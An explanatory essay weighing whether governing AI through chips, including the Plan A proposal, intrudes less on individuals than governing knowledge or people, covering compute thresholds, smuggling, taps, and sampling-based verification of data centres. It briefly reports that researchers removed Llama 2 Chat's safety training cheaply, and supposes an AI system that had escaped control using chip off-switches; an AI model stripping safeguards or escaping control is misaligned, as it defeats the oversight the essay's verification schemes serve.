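# Does governing AI through chips intrude less on individuals than governing knowledge and people?

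## What governments could monitor, and how to measure intrusion

Advocates of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through computer chips claim that this intrudes less on individuals than regulating knowledge or people. Critics doubt that a government can monitor chips without also monitoring the people who use them, and some also predict that training AI will one day need no special chips.

Governing AI through chips is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and the chips that supply it. Governments already practise it, for instance through export controls. The argument over intrusion intensified in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published Plan A, a proposal for a US-China agreement that slows AI by tracking and inspecting AI chips. Some readers thought it would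 create a global surveillance state. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, answered that the plan is mostly ordinary industrial regulation, and complained that its critics never tried to measure the harm they feared. Claims that governing chips is "less intrusive" need a measure too.

### What training takes

A general AI system is one that handles many kinds of task, as large chatbots do. Building one takes skilled people and three technical inputs, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists as data, algorithms and compute. The data is mostly text and images, much of it from the internet. The algorithms determine the model's design and how it learns. The compute comes from AI chips, which are processors for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100, which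 costs roughly $40,000.

Training is the stage that produces the model. The developer starts with a neural network, which is a huge set of adjustable numbers, and has it make predictions about the data, such as which word comes next in a sentence. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next batch slightly better, and this continues for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service gives billions of answers, so inference can take up most of a company's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

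Monitoring training can expose the data that the developer chose, whereas monitoring inference can expose what users type in. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with a good enough computer can download the model and run it at home, where no data-centre operator can observe its use.

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is a total:

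training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × fraction of top speed achieved × seconds

An executive order that the Biden administration issued in October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A limit like this, above which a rule applies, is called a compute threshold. A PlayStation 5 games console performs about 10¹³ FLOP per second. At full speed, it would need 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years, to reach the threshold, even if the model fit in its memory, which it would not. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A cluster of 20,000 of them, a size that Amazon announced in 2023, would reach the threshold in about five months at 40% of top speed, drawing more than 25 megawatts of power.

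FLOP are easy to count, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The same 20,000 chips could perform that many operations in an afternoon.

Most chips are irrelevant to monitoring AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and contrasted them with the graphics processor in a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster. Commodity hardware means computers and graphics cards that individuals can buy and run at home.

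### Four routes of control

A government that wants to slow or steer AI can act on chips, knowledge, people, or what individuals do with their own computers. Data is not listed separately because it can be copied as easily as an algorithm, and a rule on data would work much like a rule on knowledge.

Governing AI through chips appeals to regulators because chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and because very few companies make them. For example, the US export controls of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, except for consumer products such as gaming chips.

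Controls on knowledge restrict what people may research, publish or possess in writing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encrypting messages. In the UK, it has been a crime since 2015 to possess a guide to sexually abusing children, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends that crime to guides on making abuse imagery with AI, according to the UK government's factsheet. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such imagery, had already found guides circulating on how to make it with a mainstream image model.

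Governing people means deciding who may do the work, and visas are the usual tool. A state that refuses a work visa to a foreign machine-learning researcher has decided that this person may not do that work there. Sastry and colleagues argue that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what a government may do in this area, and they treat visas as one of a few contentious exceptions.

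The last thing governments could monitor is activity on private computers. Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, and a "thing" can be a program or just information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was not yet in force on that date. It is a defence to have received the thing unasked and not kept it for an unreasonable time, or to have had no cause to suspect what it was. There are further defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the communications regulator. This rule differs from an export control because the forbidden object may be in a folder on someone's laptop.

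One law or plan can use several routes. The British Act uses two. Plan A works mainly through chips, but according to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, American and Chinese regulators would also ban research directions they judge egregiously dangerous, and would make the evidence for each ban public. So a verdict on a particular plan may well differ from one on chip regulation.

### Five measures of intrusion

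Privacy regulators have had to compare intrusions for a long time, and their checklists give a starting point. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, reduces the matter to three headings in its quick-guide of 2020: how many persons a measure affects, what data it collects and for how long, and whether the data allows precise conclusions about private lives. Its longer guidelines of 2019, to which EDPS guidance of May 2025 still refers lawmakers, add effects on bystanders and on other rights. In Britain, the technology advisers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees state surveillance, drew up a *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) that also covers who stores the data and who can get at it. (It is advice, not the Commissioner's policy.)

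These checklists deal with personal data, but a rule on chips or research can burden someone without collecting any. Two of the five measures below therefore cover more than privacy law does.

1. How many individuals does the rule touch? Only human beings count, so a form that Nvidia's lawyers fill in adds nothing unless it names or constrains somebody. Bystanders do count. British practice speaks of "collateral intrusion" when investigators obtain information about people other than their target.

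2. How much does anyone learn about each of them? European courts have built up a rough ranking. They treat tracking a suspect by GPS as less intrusive than intercepting the suspect's conversations, and the Austrian government argued before one of them that data on health or sexuality deserves more protection than data on income. For AI, the low end might be a record that a customer rented so many chips for so many hours, and the high end would be the text of somebody's conversations with a chatbot.

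3. What does the rule prevent each of them from doing? The answer can be nothing at all, or paying somewhat more, or having to ask permission first, or giving something up on pain of prison. Indirect effects belong here as well: people who feel watched may stop saying or reading things that remain perfectly legal.

4. Who holds the records, or the off switch? A list of customers in a seller's files is a different thing from the same list in a police database. The off switch is peculiar to hardware. Under Plan A, the chips in data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Such a switch need not reveal anything about anyone, and yet whoever holds it has power over everyone who depends on the data centre.

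5. What recourse does a person have? In its *Schrems* judgment of 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a law which gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves violates the essence of the right to judicial protection. Heim and colleagues recommend judicial review for compute governance too, along with protection for whistleblowers and inspectors inside the regulator.

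The five measures do not add up to a single score, and a rule can be low on one and high on another. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The Leverhulme Centre counted only tens of organisations at the frontier of AI in 2024, so on those figures the ban would stop rather few people from doing what they do now. But the burden on each would be very heavy, because an individual who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

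Blanket data retention, by contrast, barely inconveniences people but can intrude seriously on their privacy. In its 2016 *Tele2* judgment, the Court of Justice examined laws that required telephone and internet companies to store traffic and location data on all their subscribers. The laws didn't stop anyone from making calls, but the court found the interference particularly serious because such data reveals people's habits, movements and social circles, even without the content of their communications. Measuring only the typical person's inconvenience would miss this interference. It would also miss the effect on society as a whole, which can be heavy even when the impact on each individual is minor, according to the EDPS guidelines.

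### Direct burden and enforcement burden

All five measures apply to both the direct burden of a rule and the burden of enforcing it. The direct burden comes from obeying the rule. The enforcement burden comes from what the authorities do to find and stop people who disobey, and includes the effects on bystanders. Alexander illustrates the difference with the American ban on cocaine. The direct effect is that people who enjoy cocaine cannot get it. Enforcing the ban brought no-knock drug raids, sniffer dogs at airports and street searches, mostly of people carrying no cocaine, and attempts to evade it strengthened the Mexican cartels.

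The British Act shows the same split for a single traveller with a phone. Possessing sexual images of children has long been illegal in the UK, and that ban directly burdens almost nobody. To enforce it, the Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds such images. If the traveller agrees, software scans the device for about 15 seconds, looking only for matches with a police database of known images, and copies nothing. A traveller who refuses without reasonable cause commits an offence and can be arrested. Officers will also seize the device for a full forensic download, which may reveal evidence of other crimes. On the second measure, how much anyone learns about a person, refusing therefore leads to far more intrusion than complying.

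Enforcement also burdens innocent people. Before the Act, the government tested the scans on volunteers, and about a fifth of the people officers asked refused. The government reported that 70% of the 44 devices officers examined yielded useful intelligence, so about 13 owners went through a search that found nothing useful.

How heavy enforcement gets depends a good deal on how many people can break the rule and how well they can hide it. A 25-megawatt cluster needs a large building, a grid connection and usually several permits, while an illegal image generator is a file that looks like any other until somebody opens it. Both factors can change, even if the wording of the rule stays the same. If a good graphics card were ever enough to train a general AI system, anyone who had one could break a rule against such training, rather than just a few dozen organisations.

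## The case that governing chips is the lighter touch

At present, only a few dozen organisations could break a rule on training the most capable AI. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties of compute that make chips easy to govern. The case for governing chips starts with these properties, but it needs a further step to explain why governing chips should be gentle on individuals.

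### Four properties of chips

A cluster that can train a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) is hard to hide. It draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households, can fill a building the size of several football fields, and may cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Outside researchers can estimate the size of such sites even in China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

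However, a state could avoid detection by burying a data centre or hiding it inside a factory. Satellite images also don't show what the computers are doing, and most data centres handle some work unrelated to AI. To find out, a regulator needs the operator to monitor its customers and report on them, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge would raise privacy concerns.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has them can keep others from using them, in the simplest case by pulling out a cable. Anyone who wants computing power must either have chips or rent them from a company that does, and while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

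Keeping chips out of a whole country has proved harder. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Trade statistics also point to smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

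A regulator can count chips and compare different models by specifications such as operations per second, memory, and the speed of their connections to other chips. Outsiders can only estimate the totals. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, because chip companies don't consistently disclose what they sell. A regulator who could demand the order books could count much more accurately. But even a perfect count in H100-equivalents wouldn't show how chips perform in practice, since it uses each chip's peak speed and ignores differences in software and memory.

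Finally, few companies can make these chips. Sastry and colleagues, using figures from 2020 to 2023, reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors and that the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML supplied every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest patterns on silicon. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control.

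Sastry and colleagues then rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties. "Talent" is their word for skilled people.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
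| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the smuggling estimates suggest that "high" is slightly generous for compute's excludability. Compute would still come out ahead if that grade were one step lower.

### Why knowledge and people are harder to govern

Data and algorithms are hard to govern mainly because people can copy them so easily. Once somebody has downloaded a paper, removing it from the original website doesn't stop them from sharing copies. Sastry and colleagues draw this lesson from the American government's failure to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s. An encryption method is mathematics, so anyone who understands it can write the program. Sastry and colleagues also worry that rules on information mostly restrict people who obey the law or live in the country that made it, and do little to stop criminals and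 foreigners.

The difference in intrusiveness is greatest when the knowledge is already public. AI companies have become much more secretive about their methods (OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2), and a secret algorithm is much easier to keep from others than a published one. Governments can also keep knowledge secret, as they have with nuclear weapon designs, but they do it with security clearances, background checks and criminal penalties, all of which fall on individuals. An algorithm has to be in somebody's head or on somebody's computer, so a rule against it is in practice a rule about what that person may read, write or keep.

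Talent scores slightly better than algorithms in the table, so feasibility alone would not rule out governing AI through its researchers. Sastry and colleagues object partly that talent is hard to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field. They also say that civil liberties "rightly" limit the governance of talent. This is a moral objection that none of the four ratings captures, and it would hold even if research ability could be measured perfectly.

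A government could also leave development alone and punish harmful uses, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues think this would fail against the most severe risks, because someone can steal a model and run a single copy on fairly little hardware. It might not be less intrusive either, because the authorities would have to inspect a great many computers to find illegal copies, whereas a rule on training lets them concentrate on a few large data centers.

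### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument that chips are the lighter touch runs roughly as follows.

1. Training the most capable general AI takes an enormous amount of compute.
2. Compute on that scale is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it.
3. So a government can control who trains such AI by dealing with a small number of firms. (From 1 and 2.)
4. To get the same control through knowledge or people, it would have to restrict what individuals may read, publish, keep or work on.
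5. The amount of compute that triggers the rule lies far above anything individuals own.
6. The government can apply the rule without examining what individuals do on the firms' computers.
7. So governing chips intrudes less on individuals than governing knowledge or people. (From 3 to 6.)

Good historical evidence supports premise 1. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Developers paid for this growth because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

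But premises 1 to 3 concern only whether the government can govern AI through chips. Mobile phones have the same four properties: a phone constantly signals to the network, the operator can cut it off, it has its own serial number, and a few companies design nearly all the processors. Yet a government that regulated AI through phones would affect almost everybody. If anything, the properties make abuse easier, because control takes less effort. Sastry and colleagues themselves call compute governance a double-edged sword that could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

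The case therefore depends mostly on premise 5, at least on the first measure of intrusion, the number of individuals a rule touches. Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails, the first of which is to exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. The American executive order of 2023 also set its thresholds far above what individuals use. Renting enough compute to reach 10²⁶ operations, one of those thresholds, would have cost at least $100 million at the time, and Sastry and colleagues thought no consumer, university lab or start-up would spend that much. The order also required reports on data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a PlayStation 5 performs 10¹³, so reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100s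 or 10 million games consoles.

Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer computing and dangerous AI computing may become harder to separate. They also note that nothing fundamental prevents someone from linking many gaming processors together to train a model.

On the second measure, how much anyone learns about each person, the argument depends on premise 6, which has some support. A cloud company can identify unusually large customers from the number and type of chips they rent, the hours they use them and how the chips connect, without opening anybody's files. If the rule applies only to direct buyers of huge amounts of compute, ordinary chatbot users never appear in the records. One of the main points in dispute is whether regulators would be content with so little information.

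Premise 4 is slightly too strong, because a knowledge rule could also be narrow. A government might forbid only the staff of the leading AI companies to publish certain methods, which would affect a few thousand people, not millions. However, each of them would bear a heavier burden than a chip buyer who fills in a form, and the rule would not cover outsiders who discovered the same method independently. The argument also assumes that the government governs chips instead of knowledge. If it governs both, individuals bear the burden of chip rules on top of the heavier burden of knowledge rules.

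### Plan A as ordinary industrial regulation

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander uses this reasoning to defend a concrete proposal, Plan A. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation and not a prediction. Alexander lists what each kind of firm would have to do. Factories that make AI chips would register with the government and be inspected. Buyers, such as Google, would do the same and would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register and admit inspectors, who would check that they were well protected against cyber-attack. Those that trained AI would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running. American chipmakers already have some similar duties.

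This list includes no private individuals. According to Alexander's companion essay, *Introducing Plan A*, the plan can do without them because the United States and China would instruct the few companies that design or manufacture AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check compliance. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way and move them to licensed sites.

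That figure looks optimistic next to the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and smugglers take steps to make customer records useless. Both numbers could still be right, because many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway. If they aren't, searching for the missing chips would be the part of the plan most likely to reach beyond big companies.

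The direct cost to consumers would probably be small. Alexander guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, though he says he doesn't know. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for a podcast, report that equipment for verifying what data centres do would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of building a new data centre. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so these duties would score very low on the third measure, what a rule prevents people from doing.

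Alexander compares Plan A with the American rules on controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that buy them must register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure, much as chip factories and data centres would under Plan A. The drugs remain cheap (a month's supply of Xanax costs $14) and America has not become a dictatorship. He thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate than Xanax, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

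The comparison is good but less reassuring than it first appears. Alexander, who writes as a doctor, calls the medicine rules extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He adds that the pharmacy enters every sale to a patient in a database that all doctors in the state can consult. So the rules reach individuals and record something about their health. Plan A's duties are lighter only if the chain stops at the company, as it does if the patient's counterpart is Google. If the counterpart is instead a person using a chatbot that runs on Google's chips, the equivalent of the pharmacy database would be a record of that person's conversations. Plan A would have regulators monitor the data centres that host finished models as well as those that train them.

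Alexander estimates that the plan would move chip-making from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is. This is a rough judgement based on three guesses, which he gives in a footnote. His own was from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. The increase is therefore anywhere from 35 to 75 points. His published end point is the median of the three guesses, but his starting point is 10 points higher than both their median and their average. The percentile also doesn't measure intrusion on individuals. An industry can be miserable to work in without anyone outside it noticing, which is more or less Alexander's point.

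The duties do worst on the fourth measure, who can switch the chips off. Sastry and colleagues think remote control of chips may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because hackers, or an AI system that had escaped control, could use it to shut down computers people depend on. Registering factories creates no comparable danger.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would also ban companies from training new open-weight models, which people can download and run at home, after 2030. Individuals would probably notice this ban more than any duty on chip firms. Alexander accepts that it would be a loss of freedom. He adds that companies may have stopped giving models away by then, since the most advanced could cost $10 billion each to train, and that nobody would search home computers for old ones.

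The ban exists because publishing a model lets everyone else skip training, the stage that chip rules control. Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise compare chips with uranium, admit that the comparison fails here. A bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium, but a person with moderate skill can use published weights without a training cluster. After Meta released Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed its safety training with only $200 and one graphics processor. A chip rule meant to keep dangerous models out of circulation therefore depends on a rule about publication, although here that rule applies to companies, not individual authors.

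### How concentrated the supply is in 2026

The market shares that Sastry and colleagues cited are several years old, and chip design has become less concentrated than those figures imply. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the company's stock of them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the roughly 20 million that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's 90% covered only graphics processors, so it was never a share of all AI chips. Still, the large majority of the world's AI compute comes from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), few enough for a regulator to manage.

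The most advanced chip manufacturing still depends on TSMC, which will make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, the most advanced kind. American export controls keep them out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. SMIC still makes AI chips for Huawei with older machines, so ASML's monopoly makes Chinese AI chips worse and scarcer but doesn't stop China from making them.

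The tightest constraint on Huawei in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and much of its 2026 output relies on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

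Huawei is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is much weaker, so the gap in computing power is far larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4%. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Epoch AI shows its calculations for each chip, so its estimate seems safer to use.

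A second supply chain is still forming. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies are set to dominate their country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, and the company is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying China chips would encourage a second supply chain.

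If Huawei succeeds, the United States can no longer govern AI chips alone. That is a serious problem for premise 3 and a reason why Plan A needs Chinese consent, but it matters less for the argument about intrusion because it does not bring any more individuals under the rules. Two governments would each supervise a few large firms, where one government might have supervised them all.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Inspectors who visited five American companies would therefore have seen most of the world's AI hardware.

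They would not necessarily have learned who was using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these shares, counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns the chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran the owners' products, from search to advertising, or served other cloud customers. A regulator has to ask the cloud companies to find out which customer is doing what.

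## The case that watching chips already means watching people

Critics of compute governance argue that a government which can question cloud companies about their customers can trace the use of chips down to individuals, even when those customers are companies. A start-up that rents chips, for example, has users of its own, who may type their medical worries or business plans into its chatbot. If the critics are right, their argument casts doubt on premise 6 of the argument for chips, which assumes that a government can apply chip rules without examining what individuals do on the companies' computers.

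### Three routes from the chip to the person

Customer identification is the mildest way that watching chips involves watching people. A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to identify its customers and keep or report records about them. The Trump administration imposed such duties on chipmakers in January 2026 as a condition of selling certain chips to China, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At a cloud company, a customer might open an account with a name and some proof of identity. The billing system would record how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and the company would send the government a report when the total passes a threshold.

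So far only big customers end up in government files. But a developer could avoid the report by spreading the work across many accounts. The 20,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁶ operations in five months could be rented through 1,000 accounts with 20 chips each, and a university lab might well rent that many. To catch this, the cloud company would need to know who is behind its small accounts too, so small customers might have to be identified even if only big ones are reported. The split would be hard to hide, though, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the company would probably notice 1,000 supposedly separate customers doing that. A record of a name, a payment method and a number of chip-hours also reveals little about anyone's private life.

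Inspecting what a data centre runs goes further. The same chip can do training or inference, so a government that limits training has to check that chips said to be answering users' questions aren't secretly training a model. Many proposals do this by tapping network cables to copy the data passing through them, then replaying some of it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on the much busier lines inside it about 0.2 to 1.5%. For the replay, an inspector runs some of the recorded inputs through the declared model on a separate computer and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If they match, the chips were doing what the company declared.

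For inference, the recorded inputs are users' conversations. An inspector needs the conversation to replay it, so somebody has to keep it for as long as the inspector might ask for it. This is hard to reconcile with zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store what users send to a model or receive from it.

The last route is for a government to read users' exchanges with AI models directly. Encryption protects a message on its way to the data centre, but the model normally works on readable text, so whoever controls a tap in the right place can read it. Companies already monitor some of these exchanges themselves. After a mass shooting killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's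 leaders decided not to. Alexander uses this case to show that people already live with the kind of monitoring they fear from chip rules.

### The charge against Plan A

In July 2026 a critic on the discussion forum LessWrong argued in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A would bring nearly all inference into places where governments could read it as plain text through optical taps. The AI Futures Project expects almost the whole economy to run on AI by then, so the critic thinks it would be technically trivial for a government to spy on nearly everything, including business advice, engineering work and the strategies of people running for office. The ban on new open-weight models would make this worse, since nobody could avoid the surveillance by running an equally good model at home.

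Plan A does offer consumers some privacy. By the critic's account, it sets three worldwide caps on the compute used for inference:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents with zero data retention;
- 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that providers would keep some conversations at random and delete the rest;
- 100 billion with no zero data retention at all.

The critic concludes that only a few comparatively stupid AIs would be private. On these figures, the fully private tier would have a millionth of the unprotected tier's compute, and the two private tiers together would have about a thousandth. A Plan A author who replied to the critique didn't dispute the numbers.

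The top cap is 5,000 times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, so it presumably applies to the mid-2030s. Plan A would cap the United States alone at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review that quotes the plan at length. The two private tiers together would be only 2% of even that smaller total. The middle tier is still five times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, which should be plenty for chatbots like today's. The fully private tier is only 0.5% of that amount, and the whole world would have to share it.

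A share of chips is also different from a share of conversations. Asking for a recipe uses far less compute than running thousands of AI engineers, so the private tiers could cover much more than 2% of what individuals say to chatbots. But a political campaign or a business would probably want the strongest AI available, which would be in the unprotected tier. The critic is therefore right that the most sensitive conversations would be the least private, though "basically everything" overstates how much of ordinary people's chat would be exposed.

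The most damaging criticism of Plan A is that the United States and China could drop its privacy terms and keep the rest. The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, since each could destroy the other's AI chips. The critic found nothing comparable to hold either government to zero data retention. If both abandoned it and kept the taps, neither would have much reason to punish the other. Another participant in the discussion asked why China would sign Plan A at all when it could have the same plan without the privacy.

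One reader gave a partial answer, arguing that European governments would want to use AI for state secrets and might insist that several countries audit the service to make sure no other country was spying. Ordinary customers could then use the same service. AI companies might also compete on privacy, because Plan A would leave them with models of similar ability. The critic doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreign citizens and preferred to rely on start-ups that sell private inference. Those start-ups depend on open-weight models, so the ban would hurt them too.

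### Worse than the alternatives?

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* reports that Plan A's postscript asks critics to judge the plan against real alternatives. A member of the AI Futures Project made that comparison in reply to the critique, arguing that the possibilities for surveillance would be even worse under the project's Plans B, C and D, which range from sabotaging China's AI projects to simply racing for superintelligence. Under Plan A, the member argued, more companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see far more of how companies train it and how governments regulate it, so abuse would be harder. Only Plan S, an almost complete shutdown of AI development, could seriously be called less frightening.

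Even that exception is doubtful. Plan S would ban AI research in all major nations, and *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that slowing progress tenfold this way would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". The line between forbidden and legitimate research would be too blurry for a taboo to be enough. If so, the plan that relies most on controlling knowledge would also need the most spying on researchers, which supports the case for chips.

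Another reader asked whether the American government could already spy on any conversation with a model that runs on a company's servers. Somebody answered that it can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. The government could lie about its reason, but it would have to lie to the company. With its own taps, it wouldn't have to give the company a reason at all. It might be able to learn a similar amount about a person either way, but taps would be much more intrusive on the fourth measure, who holds the records.

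The reply is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but it doesn't show that governing chips leaves individuals alone, because even the least bad plan available could involve monitoring everybody's conversations. More importantly for this question, the Plan A author conceded in the same reply that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. If that is true, which depends on how much an inspector needs to see, controlling chips mostly doesn't require reading people's conversations.

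### What an inspector needs to see

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines an early design for using chips to check how AI models are trained. AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with the log, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. They would learn whether the run had followed the rules, while the developer kept the model and the data confidential. The paper lists problems that still had to be solved. Because the design was for training, it did not have to deal with millions of users' conversations.

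Later designs do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one that separates recording evidence from examining it:

1. Taps copy the data centre's traffic, and a secure device computes a hash of each record. A hash is a short code that identifies a record but doesn't reveal what is in it.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, with a digital signature. The data centre's operator keeps the text.
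3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching records into an isolated computer.
4. That computer checks the records against their hashes, reruns the work, and releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, for instance "match" or "no match".

Random sampling keeps the number of opened records small. If a fraction *f* of the records hides forbidden work, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then

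chance of missing all the forbidden work = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 500, the chance of missing the cheating is about 0.7%. So 500 conversations out of billions could be enough to catch a company that cheated on 1% of its work, and no human would need to read any of them. One participant in a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* extends the idea to cables. The inspector would sample them at random, so the data-centre operator could never predict which one was being observed. The participant calls this a "panopticon", although only the operator is left uncertain about what is being watched.

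A zero-knowledge proof could be even more private. With this cryptographic method, the operator proves that an answer came from the declared model without showing the inspector the model or the conversation. Such proofs are extremely slow to produce. In one set of experiments on tiny models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. But inspectors could again rely on sampling. At that speed, an operator that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove about one in every billion tokens (the words or parts of words that a model produces). Longer conversations might require considerably more computation, so the method may become practical only later.

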